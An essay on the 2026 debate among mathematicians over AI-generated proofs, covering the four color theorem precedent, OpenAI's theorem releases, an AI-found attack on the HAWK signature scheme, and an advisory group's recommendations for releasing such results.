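Mathematicians had this argument fifty years ago about a proof to which computers contributed much less. In 1852 Francis Guthrie, while coloring a map of England's counties, noticed that four colors were enough to give different colors to any two counties that share a stretch of border. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for every map. They later wrote that mathematicians who hadn't followed the work leading up to the proof were "rather dismayed" by its use of computers.

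The strategy is quite easy to follow. Each region becomes a dot, and lines join the dots of neighboring regions. The dots must then be colored with four colors so that no line joins two of the same color. Adding lines can only make this harder, so it is enough to deal with networks that consist entirely of triangles, as *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) explains. There are infinitely many of these, so checking them one at a time won't work. Suppose instead that some network needs five colors, and take the smallest one that does. Appel and Haken drew up a finite list of patches such that every triangulated network contains at least one of them. They then showed that none of the patches can occur in a smallest counterexample, so no counterexample exists.

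The simplest patch is a dot with only three neighbors. If you remove it, the smaller network needs only four colors, because the original was the smallest exception. The three neighbors use at most three of the colors, which leaves one for the dot when you put it back. For larger patches, you have to work through possible colorings of the ring of dots around them. The computer did this for the patches on the list, which numbered well over a thousand.

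*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's description of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, another 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 microfiche pages and about 1,200 hours of computer time. A person could in principle have done the computer's work by hand, but a single patch with a ring of 14 dots would have taken about 3,000 hours.

After the computer proof of the four color theorem, anyone who trusted the program knew that four colors were enough for any map. But the proof dealt with patches of the map one by one and gave no common reason why four should be the right number.

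In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent reader can go through all of it and be convinced by reasoning alone. Nobody had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so accepting it meant relying on evidence that a computer had run correctly, much as a chemist relies on an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof. Critics replied that traditional proofs also rest on such evidence whenever they involve calculation, so the change was smaller than he claimed. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute with Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

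Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people simply still wanted to understand it. He was only partly right, because there were also doubts about correctness. Rumors of errors circulated for years, and the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford held that anyone offering a computer-assisted proof must prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers.

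According to *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), a formal proof in 2005 settled one of the two complaints, the doubt about the theorem, by moving trust from referees to verification. Interest in a better proof continued, which suggests that doubt was not the whole problem. Understanding why four colors are enough has turned out to be much harder than becoming certain that they are. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a new proof, but it still relies on computer programs, half a century after the first one.

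Mathematicians have learned to reuse the proof's method and found new questions to ask, even though nobody can comfortably read the whole proof. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", but he also reported equivalent formulations, a new proof and progress on generalizations. The 2026 paper adds a fast method for finding a coloring, with a running time almost proportional to the size of the map.

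This counts against the strictest version of the view. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof no human mathematician can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing, although they allow that merely knowing a statement is true may help prove others. The four-color proof contributed a good deal, but its human authors understood the strategy and left only the cases to the machine. If an AI system also invents the strategy, people might have much less to build on, depending on how well the system explains it.

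### From landmarks to textbooks

The Fields Medalists' declaration, which Tao posted on September 11, describes what used to happen after somebody solved a famous problem. Its 25 signatories won their medals between 1978 (Pierre Deligne) and 2026 (Yu Deng) and include all four 2022 winners. The declaration grew out of about a week of discussions. Tao regretted not having time to consult more widely, but the group thought the situation was too urgent to wait.

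The signatories compare famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses that let mathematicians measure how well they understood their subject. Solving one used to be a certain sign of new insights. Other mathematicians would then study the solution, give talks about it and simplify it, until a graduate student or even an undergraduate could learn it from a textbook. Decades or centuries later, a few of the ideas became tools for everyone. The solution was an early step in this process. The signatories warn that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to take care of them.

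The signatories also fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". The last phrase recalls Thurston, whom *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes as writing that mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new". But the machines produce more than "true/false" statements. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI published a manuscript and a Lean proof. The declaration also doesn't explain how correct results would destroy fertile ground.

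Thurston's 1994 essay suggests an explanation. Early in his career he worked on foliations, a branch of geometry about dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". He thought this happened because his papers were so hard to learn from that they discouraged newcomers, and because there was little credit left for anyone else, not because the subject was exhausted. He had assumed that other people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems of their own.

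He behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, and that field flourished. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, concentrated on teaching the background, and was slow to publish everything he could prove.

These are one man's recollections of two fields, which may have differed in other ways. Still, they make the declaration's fear much more believable. They also suggest that a human mathematician can do the same damage with correct theorems, and can avoid it by releasing them differently.

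### Whether you can use an answer without understanding it

Cohn's essay appeared four days after the declaration and makes a bolder claim, that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. Cohn doubts that people can get what they need by asking mathematicians for answers without explanations. People who lack the relevant understanding probably won't ask the question that would help them most, and an answer mathematicians come up with in isolation probably won't be what anyone else needs. This is why applied mathematics often requires deep collaboration. The Navier–Stokes result illustrates the point reasonably well, since you need to know quite a lot to see that OpenAI settled the versions with an outside force and that engineers can carry on as before.

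Understanding is also hard to pass on. Cohn says that no teacher, book or video can give it to a passive learner, and that learners have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. A discovery that the mathematical community never works through in this way remains "just words on a page". His title borrows the programmers' term "technical debt", the work that quick, untidy code leaves for later. An impenetrable solution similarly leaves the work of explaining it to someone else.

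Cohn tried for many years to solve the problem for which Maryna Viazovska won her Fields Medal, and he considers her success a gain even for him, because it opened up work that he could join. He contrasts her solution with Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. Even if that proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully, and it has had much less impact than one would hope.

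The Mochizuki example doesn't quite support Cohn's claim. Many number theorists, including Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, doubt that the proof is valid, and that doubt alone would stop them from using it. If Lean certified a proof of the abc conjecture, mathematicians could immediately rely on the many results the conjecture implies, even if nobody understood the argument. So people can make some use of an answer they don't understand. Cohn is more convincing when he says that somebody has to understand enough to choose the question and see where the answer applies.

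### Why mathematics differs from chess and Go

Buckmaster called the events of September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. An essay in Boston Review describes an argument that many mathematicians have been hearing: people said AI could never solve Go, but it did, and mathematics is also a game, so AI will "solve" mathematics too.

People still play chess and Go, and mathematicians could likewise keep doing mathematics for its own sake. De Toffoli and Duede find some merit in this idea. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes the aim of a game, which is to win, from the purpose of playing it; nobody plays Twister mainly to win, for example. But they consider the idea an unnecessary retreat, because mathematics was never that kind of game.

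De Toffoli and Duede argue that a certified answer isn't yet a solution, and they compare OpenAI's result to the "42" that a computer gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which Lean can check, from an intelligible one, which conveys ideas that people can grasp and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. They think a genuine proof needs to be both, so they object just as strongly to an inspiring argument that doesn't establish its conclusion. They also quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says that proof matters for Navier–Stokes because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

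The other reason is that, besides solving problems, mathematicians invent concepts, unify distant areas, teach, and decide which questions to ask. Unlike chess players, who have a goal fixed by the rules, they have to keep working out what they want to achieve.

This is partly a disagreement about the word "solve". You could accept all the facts and still say that OpenAI solved the problem but didn't explain the solution. The broader account of mathematics is more convincing, but it doesn't show that only people can invent concepts or choose questions.

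Not everyone who values proofs for the understanding they give is pessimistic about AI. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) calls understanding the purpose of mathematicians, but thinks they should take communal pride when a language model produces a new mathematical idea, because such models let people draw on knowledge that others have accumulated.

### Whose understanding counts

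Humans have already written proofs that almost no one can understand. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, which are a bit like the primes among whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which is more than ten thousand pages long. *Passages of Proof* groups this proof with computer-assisted proofs as "unconventional". Most people who use the classification have never read the proof, but they would hate to lose the theorem.

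A defender can reply that somebody understood each part when they wrote it, and that other specialists could ask them about it. Experts have also spent decades writing a shorter and better organized version, which they would be unlikely to do if knowing the result were enough. This is a good reply, but it implies that understanding is a matter of degree, is spread over a community, and can fade as members of that community die. A machine-made proof that three specialists have studied carefully might then be better understood than parts of the classification.

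Machines may come to understand mathematics too. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities to reason, and deliberately leaves open whether they belong to students, experts, computer programs or neural networks. He points out that if you say a student understands complex analysis, you will explain what you mean by listing what the student can do. By that standard, an AI system that finds proofs, reuses the methods and asks good questions has a lot of understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson, summarizing Rav in February, wrote that automated provers "are not the kinds of things that can have new ideas at all", a claim that is very hard to maintain after the summer's results.

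Anyone who holds this view has to explain why *human* understanding matters. Thurston put "people" in italics but took the point for granted. Cohn offers a practical reason, that people need understanding to work out what they need to know. This reason will weaken if machines become better at helping people work that out. He also says that understanding how the world works is part of what makes life meaningful. No advance in AI can refute that, but it makes the case for mathematics more like the case for chess, which people go on playing because they value it. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that understanding the mathematics of fluids teaches someone about the world, while playing chess mostly teaches them about chess.

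Enayat also asks what happens when AI builds increasingly on results that AI produced. He recalls Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which generations of scientists study an alien ocean and largely fail to understand it. People in that position would have trouble judging whether the machines were working on anything that mattered to them.

The public, which pays for much of this research, may care more about answers than about whether mathematicians understand them. Cohn and the Fields Medalists would reply that the public has always benefited through people who understood the ideas well enough to adapt them. The historical evidence supports them, but it comes from a time when only people could do the adapting. Thurston himself conceded that people sometimes want a validated result only "so that they can quote it and rely on it".

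## The view that a correct answer has value however it was found

Someone who only wants to rely on a theorem may not care who proved it. Many people inside and outside mathematics think a correct answer adds to knowledge as soon as people can trust it, and that explanations can come later. AI companies have an obvious interest in this view, but so do engineers, cryptographers and anyone else who uses theorems without studying their proofs.

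### OpenAI's reasons, and Boaz Barak's

When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, it said it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress" and described helping scientists as a major goal. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, on October 6, it said it hoped its new results would "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". It also wanted to keep testing unreleased models on research problems, since it was preparing to offer scientists the model that had produced these results. It promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results found by AI.

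Informing the world about AI is a good reason to publish a proof, but it applies equally to proofs of no mathematical interest. The hope of further progress in mathematics, however, depends on the theorems' value. A company that pays for workshops on understanding the theorems presumably doesn't think publishing the answers is enough.

Boaz Barak makes a fuller case in *Math after AI*, which he posted on the blog Windows on Theory on August 24, a month after Tao's congress talk and more than six weeks before the Caltech lecture. According to his website, Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, where he works on AI alignment and safety. So he has a stake in the argument, though he writes that he shares both the excitement and the grief of his colleagues.

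Barak points out that Archimedes, Newton, Euler, Gauss and von Neumann were all deeply interested in applications. He argues that anyone who shares that interest would lose too much by turning down discoveries made with AI. Weinreich proposes that departments favor AI-free papers, but Barak asks whether such a paper may cite a result found with AI. Forbidding the citation would make the author ignore a known truth, but allowing it would mean the paper already depends on AI.

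Barak expects people to keep up by using more powerful abstractions, as existing ones already let undergraduates learn in a few years what took thousands of years to discover. People may then skip some steps of a proof, just as nobody today checks that a program has multiplied two large numbers correctly. This comparison gives a better reason to trust the skipped steps than to think people would still understand the proof. Anyone who uses the product knows what multiplication is and could do a smaller one by hand, but they may not have a similar grasp of a strange new proof. Barak thinks it would be unwise to replace curious people with "artificial scholarly communities" any time soon.

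Some mathematicians with no such tie to OpenAI were also impressed. The New York Times gathered reactions to the October 6 release in a report that The Straits Times reprinted as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, judged one of the proofs by the standard he would apply to a person's work: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal."

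In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that the group blog Proofs and Prompts began two days after the release, Roman Sauer described one of his favorite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was stunned, and concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do. He learned something about his own method within a day or so, though he could do this because he already understood the method.

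### A counterexample that few people were looking for

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point away from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1, and counting four per point counts each pair twice.

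You can do better by changing which distance counts as one unit. On a grid of whole-number points, eight points lie at distance √5 from any given point, since you can go one step across and two up, or two across and one up, in any combination of directions. If you shrink the grid until √5 becomes 1, you get about 4*n* pairs. The distance √65 is better still, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². That gives each point sixteen neighbors, or about 8*n* pairs in a large grid. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős obtained

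$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant *c*. As *n* grows, log log *n* grows without limit, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero.

Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better. For any fixed *δ* above zero, however small, he expected every sufficiently large set of *n* points to have fewer than *n*^(1+*δ*) unit-distance pairs. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof. In 1984 three mathematicians proved an upper limit of about *n*^(4/3), and since then nobody had significantly improved either that limit or the grid.

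On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed *δ* above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains and simplifies the construction. You can think of the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates, and let *f* grow.

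In each system there are many numbers whose every coordinate has absolute value 1. Take a bounded region of the system and join two of its points whenever they differ by one of these special numbers. Then throw away all the coordinates except one. What remains is a set of points in the plane, and each joined pair is exactly one unit apart. The region has at most *A^f* points and, ignoring a factor of 2, at least *B^f* joined pairs, for two constants with *B* greater than *A*. The number of pairs is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power

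$$\frac{\log B}{\log A},$$

which is the same number above 1 for every *f*. For Erdős's grids, the corresponding exponent sinks back toward 1.

Any positive *δ* refutes the conjecture, and the simplified proof gives one of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 0.014. Even then, *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until *n* has more than 70 digits, so the theorem won't help anybody arrange real objects, and its direct value was to correct a belief.

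That belief had kept people from looking for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, thinks most human effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who had thought about the problem a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. The hint "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to encode, but it gives more than one bit of information to someone who expects the conjecture to be true. In information theory, learning that a statement is false gives you log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability you had assigned to its being false. At even odds that is one bit, and at 10% it is about 3.3.

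Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the expertise of the paper's nine authors could have found a counterexample a month earlier, in about the time they spent on OpenAI's proof. But without the claimed proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. If Wood is right, learning that the conjecture was false would have been very valuable even without a proof.

Settling a question also redirects mathematicians' effort. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model 'Disproved' a Famous Math Conjecture* describes how Sawin received OpenAI's email late on a Friday or early that Saturday, spent the whole weekend on it, and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving the result. The references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) include a MathOverflow question, asked the day after the announcement, about how large the exponent can be. An answer followed within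 two days, and a dataset of improved numbers by June 6. But Sawin had read and understood the proof, and this one was rather easy to understand, since experts could digest the argument in a few pages.

Counterexamples may teach less than proofs. Bloom was excited by the result, then slightly less so when he learned it was a counterexample. A proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, and he thinks some colleagues will be disappointed by "how little this tells us". Goldberg is harsher about the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It takes a few lines and anyone can check it, but in Goldberg's view it "doesn't really teach us anything". Even so, mathematicians can now stop trying to prove a claim that had stood since 1884.

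### Using a theorem whose proof you haven't read

Computer scientists have published many results that assume the Unique Games Conjecture is true. One concerns dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known fast method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

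OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post published the next day, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked toward a proof for years, told him that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. Even so, everyone could immediately treat those earlier results, which had assumed the conjecture, as proven. For example, an algorithm designer who had not read the proof could stop looking for a fast method that guarantees 90%.

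A refutation would have been just as easy to use. The earlier results would have lost their support, and researchers could have stopped relying on them without studying the argument.

People still have to understand the statement being proved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Cohn's point that people need understanding to choose a useful question also still holds, but researchers had chosen these questions years before and needed only the answers.

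The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen thinks people will have to rely on some proofs they can't follow. In his August talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) predicted that some of the proofs needed to defend against AI codebreaking may be elegant and others "so complex it is basically beyond human comprehension". People who bank online would benefit from such a theorem even if they didn't read its proof, and few of them read the proofs now.

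### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets you check that a message or piece of software comes from its supposed sender. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who works out the secret key can forge signatures. Since large quantum computers would break most of the signature schemes in use today, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been running a competition for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, reached the third round in May 2026. It was fast, its signatures were only 555 bytes, and it needed only whole-number arithmetic.

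The cryptographic scheme HAWK starts with a very regular lattice, a grid of points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and disguises it with a transformation. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found one after an extensive search of the literature. One of the model's agents dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

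One Anthropic researcher supervised the agents and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key of HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK would have lost much of its appeal. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

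The attack on HAWK fits this view well because you can check that it works without understanding the symmetry. You generate a key, run the code and compare the answer with the real key. Finding the attack quickly was also useful, because nobody had deployed HAWK and so no bank or software company had to replace anything.

Anthropic found it much harder to check its other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attack requires an impossible amount of data, so nobody can run it in full. The model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

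AI had also helped show that a proposed attack on HAWK was mistaken. In June, four researchers proposed a method that would recover the secret key quickly if several assumptions about numbers held. Saarinen spent two days testing it with AI models. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of the scheme, and in none of 51 when he doubled the dimension. He traced the failure to one false assumption and published his finding on July 5.

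The designers' account makes the AI's achievement look smaller. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the cryptographer Daan van Gent says that an attack he and a colleague were already developing lacked only one modest step. A person reached similar results later the same week. "The harder part is finding the right direction in the first place," says Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers. The AI may therefore have found the answer only slightly sooner than people would have. People had also supplied the theorem that made the symmetry worth looking for.

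### Whether anyone gains from holding results back

Aaronson calls it "totally untenable" to say that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their open problems with AI. He sees no argument that holding back would serve the public rather than some mathematicians' careers. He says anyone may try the problems, even "a hated corporation", and nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers have models that can solve them. He does want mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, especially on the technology's wider dangers.

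Some economists had made a similar complaint in September. Loh reported that Joshua Gans saw in the mathematicians' protests "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field", while Tyler Cowen disagreed with the protests but rejected the most cynical interpretations of them. Goldberg is very worried about the profession but also wanted the results released. In an essay dated September 28, when people already expected another large release, Goldberg said OpenAI should simply put its statements and Lean certificates on a web page, since mathematicians don't need coddling and "there is no advantage in holding back truth".

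Mathematicians' private interest in the problems doesn't show that they are wrong. Henry Wilton cares about at least thirteen of the problems in the October 6 release. In his contribution to the Proofs and Prompts collection, he describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and says that "the value they have is the value we have given them". If the problems also help to train people whose work benefits the public, using them up carelessly harms the public. Aaronson's argument works against mathematicians who want to keep the problems for their own enjoyment, but not against Wilton.

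Goldberg's remark about truth is also too strong as a general rule. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and kept it from the public until late July. If HAWK had already been protecting bank transfers, almost everyone would have wanted that delay. Publishing most theorems in pure mathematics poses no comparable danger, so a company that wants to withhold one needs some other reason.

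### How far the examples reach

The unit-distance construction refuted a widely held belief and the HAWK attack had a direct use, but most theorems do neither. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results of October 6 and describe most of the others as general proofs.

Some of those general proofs confirmed what experts already believed. One shows that any problem a computer can solve with very little memory and some random choices can also be solved with very little memory and no randomness. Aaronson calls this one of the great conjectures of its area, but says its truth was never in serious doubt. By the measure used above, someone who was already 99% sure gains less than a fiftieth of a bit from the answer alone, so nearly all of the result's other value must come from the proof.

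Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of them breaks a barrier from the 1960s by computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The new bound raises the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. For a billion data points, ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one step in a trillion.

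Barak answers that people are very bad at predicting which mathematics will be useful. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to find one for many years. People later used number theory in public-key cryptography and relativity in GPS. It therefore makes sense to keep theorems that look useless, since storing them takes almost no resources. But somebody, or something, still has to notice where a stored theorem applies.

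Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the papers, some of their work with those ideas would have practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the center, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" both the understanding and the applications to AI. The HAWK attack is a small example of such outsourcing, since the machine found a use for a theorem that people had proved. If machines can do this regularly, even theorems nobody has read could turn out to be useful. People would still have to decide what they wanted, as Anthropic did when it chose HAWK.

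### Mathematical truth and the people who understand it

On October 7, the day after the release, Goldberg stopped editing the essay and added a postscript. In it, Goldberg predicts that the new results will turn out to be true, and says that AI threatens "the human infrastructure that we have built for understanding mathematics" but not mathematical truth, which exists regardless of what anyone does. That infrastructure includes the journals, the training of students and how departments decide whom to hire.

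Given this distinction, Goldberg can consistently want OpenAI to publish everything and mathematicians to reduce the rewards for solving problems. The distinction also makes the value of an answer less automatic than defenders of this view suggest. If mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone proves them, a machine that proves one adds only to what people can know, and people need some of that infrastructure to use that knowledge.

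Goldberg compares a Lean proof to walking directions that tell you to lift your left foot, move it six inches and avoid the pebble. You would reach your destination without learning the route. A cryptographer who needs to know whether a key is safe only needs the correct answer. But Goldberg is thinking of calculus and number theory, where long study by curious people led to practical benefits that nobody could have predicted. Releasing true theorems could therefore still do damage if it drove such people away.

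## The view that AI companies should stop, or should release results differently

Goldberg would have been satisfied if OpenAI had put its theorems and Lean certificates on a web page. Other mathematicians asked for more in September and October 2026. Some wanted AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. Some wanted the companies to follow the same publishing rules as mathematicians. Others wanted mathematicians to stop working with the companies altogether.

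You can make any one of these demands without the others. A company could follow every publishing standard and still keep its best model to itself, and a mathematician could refuse to deal with OpenAI while using another company's model every day. The demands also face different objections. If the public wants the answers, that is a reason against a halt, but hardly a reason against proper citations.

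### The dispute over the fluid equations

Much of the anger in September came from a quarrel over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted their blowup proof for the Euler equations the night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. They had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reported that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it had learned about from his and his collaborators' work, and whether private Codex material could have played a role. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. He said that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"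 Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all of these allegations. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI gave its own account on September 8. It said it had started work after hearing a rumor, and realized only later that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Once it had a verified proof, it contacted them to offer a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognizing their priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

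The two sides agree that OpenAI started its work after hearing a rumor about the pair's, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. They disagree about whether the mathematical idea leaked. Buckmaster was suspicious largely because OpenAI had also used a smooth outside force, an approach that hardly anyone else he knew was trying. But OpenAI says it gave the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet that included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. The agents could therefore have arrived at the same approach without a leak, though this doesn't prove that there was none. No independent investigation appears to have settled the matter, and outsiders would probably need OpenAI's training records to do so.

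Mills points to a conflict of interest that remains even if OpenAI's account is entirely right. Mathematicians buy research tools from a company that can then spend millions of dollars competing with them. OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what its business customers type, and that people with personal accounts can opt out, but those rules don't address rumors.

### What the advisory group recommended

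The Fields Medalists' declaration, which Tao posted on September 11, called on the companies to address the problem urgently. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

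OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, announced that the company's new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's first job was to advise on how to release the solutions.

AGMAI published the advice on September 29 as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It opens with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The remaining recommendations are for labs that continue anyway. The group also wanted labs to release significant results as soon as possible, which is compatible with the first request because a lab can stop producing secret results and still release the ones it has.

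Before writing the recommendations, AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. It says that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported what it proposed, though there was no vote on the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in such a form may well have stronger opinions than their colleagues. The survey also concerned one specific situation, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but given no details.

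AGMAI starts from the old norm that mathematicians should understand the argument of any paper they publish, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result should follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks.

For a result that nobody understands yet, the company has to do more. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. Language models may not do this as well as mathematicians would, but AGMAI doesn't accept that as an excuse for leaving the whole job to others.

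The company should then deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, where each has a permanent identifier and readers can see later changes. It should formalize the proofs as far as possible and make clear when a formal proof assumes standard results. AGMAI also wants the formal statement in a separate file, so that software can check the proof against it. This would make a mistyped statement easier to find, though it wouldn't prevent one.

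With every result, the company should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also document how it came to use AI on that problem. After a bulk release, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

Records like these would have helped in the Buckmaster dispute. Dated prompts would show what OpenAI's researchers told the agents, though not what the model had learned in training. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but no one else could judge the dispute from prompts shown only to those two.

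Finally, AGMAI wants the companies to fund the work of understanding their results without directing it. It says that existing nonprofit institutions, with established ways of distributing money, should decide what to support, and that the amount should depend on how important and complicated the results are. Alonso's Spanish summary, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), mentions grants and conferences as possible uses. It adds that the group called for fair access to the models, so that science doesn't split into people who have them and people who don't.

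### How far OpenAI followed the advice

A week later, OpenAI published its 372 results. It said it had been consulting AGMAI and had "drawn on their advice" and on the public recommendations in deciding how to release the results. The table compares what the group asked for with what OpenAI said it was doing.

| Recommendation from AGMAI | What OpenAI announced on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | It will continue, to help prepare the model for release |
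| Find and cite related ideas | Rules for citing and revising the papers, and a promise of better citations in future releases |
| Write readable papers | A promise of better exposition in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | A GitHub repository under OpenAI's own account, while it explores community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts and a summary of its reasoning | An unnamed internal model, ten summaries of its reasoning and no mention of prompts |
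| Give the time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro usage, averaging roughly three hours per result |
| Formalize as far as possible | Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
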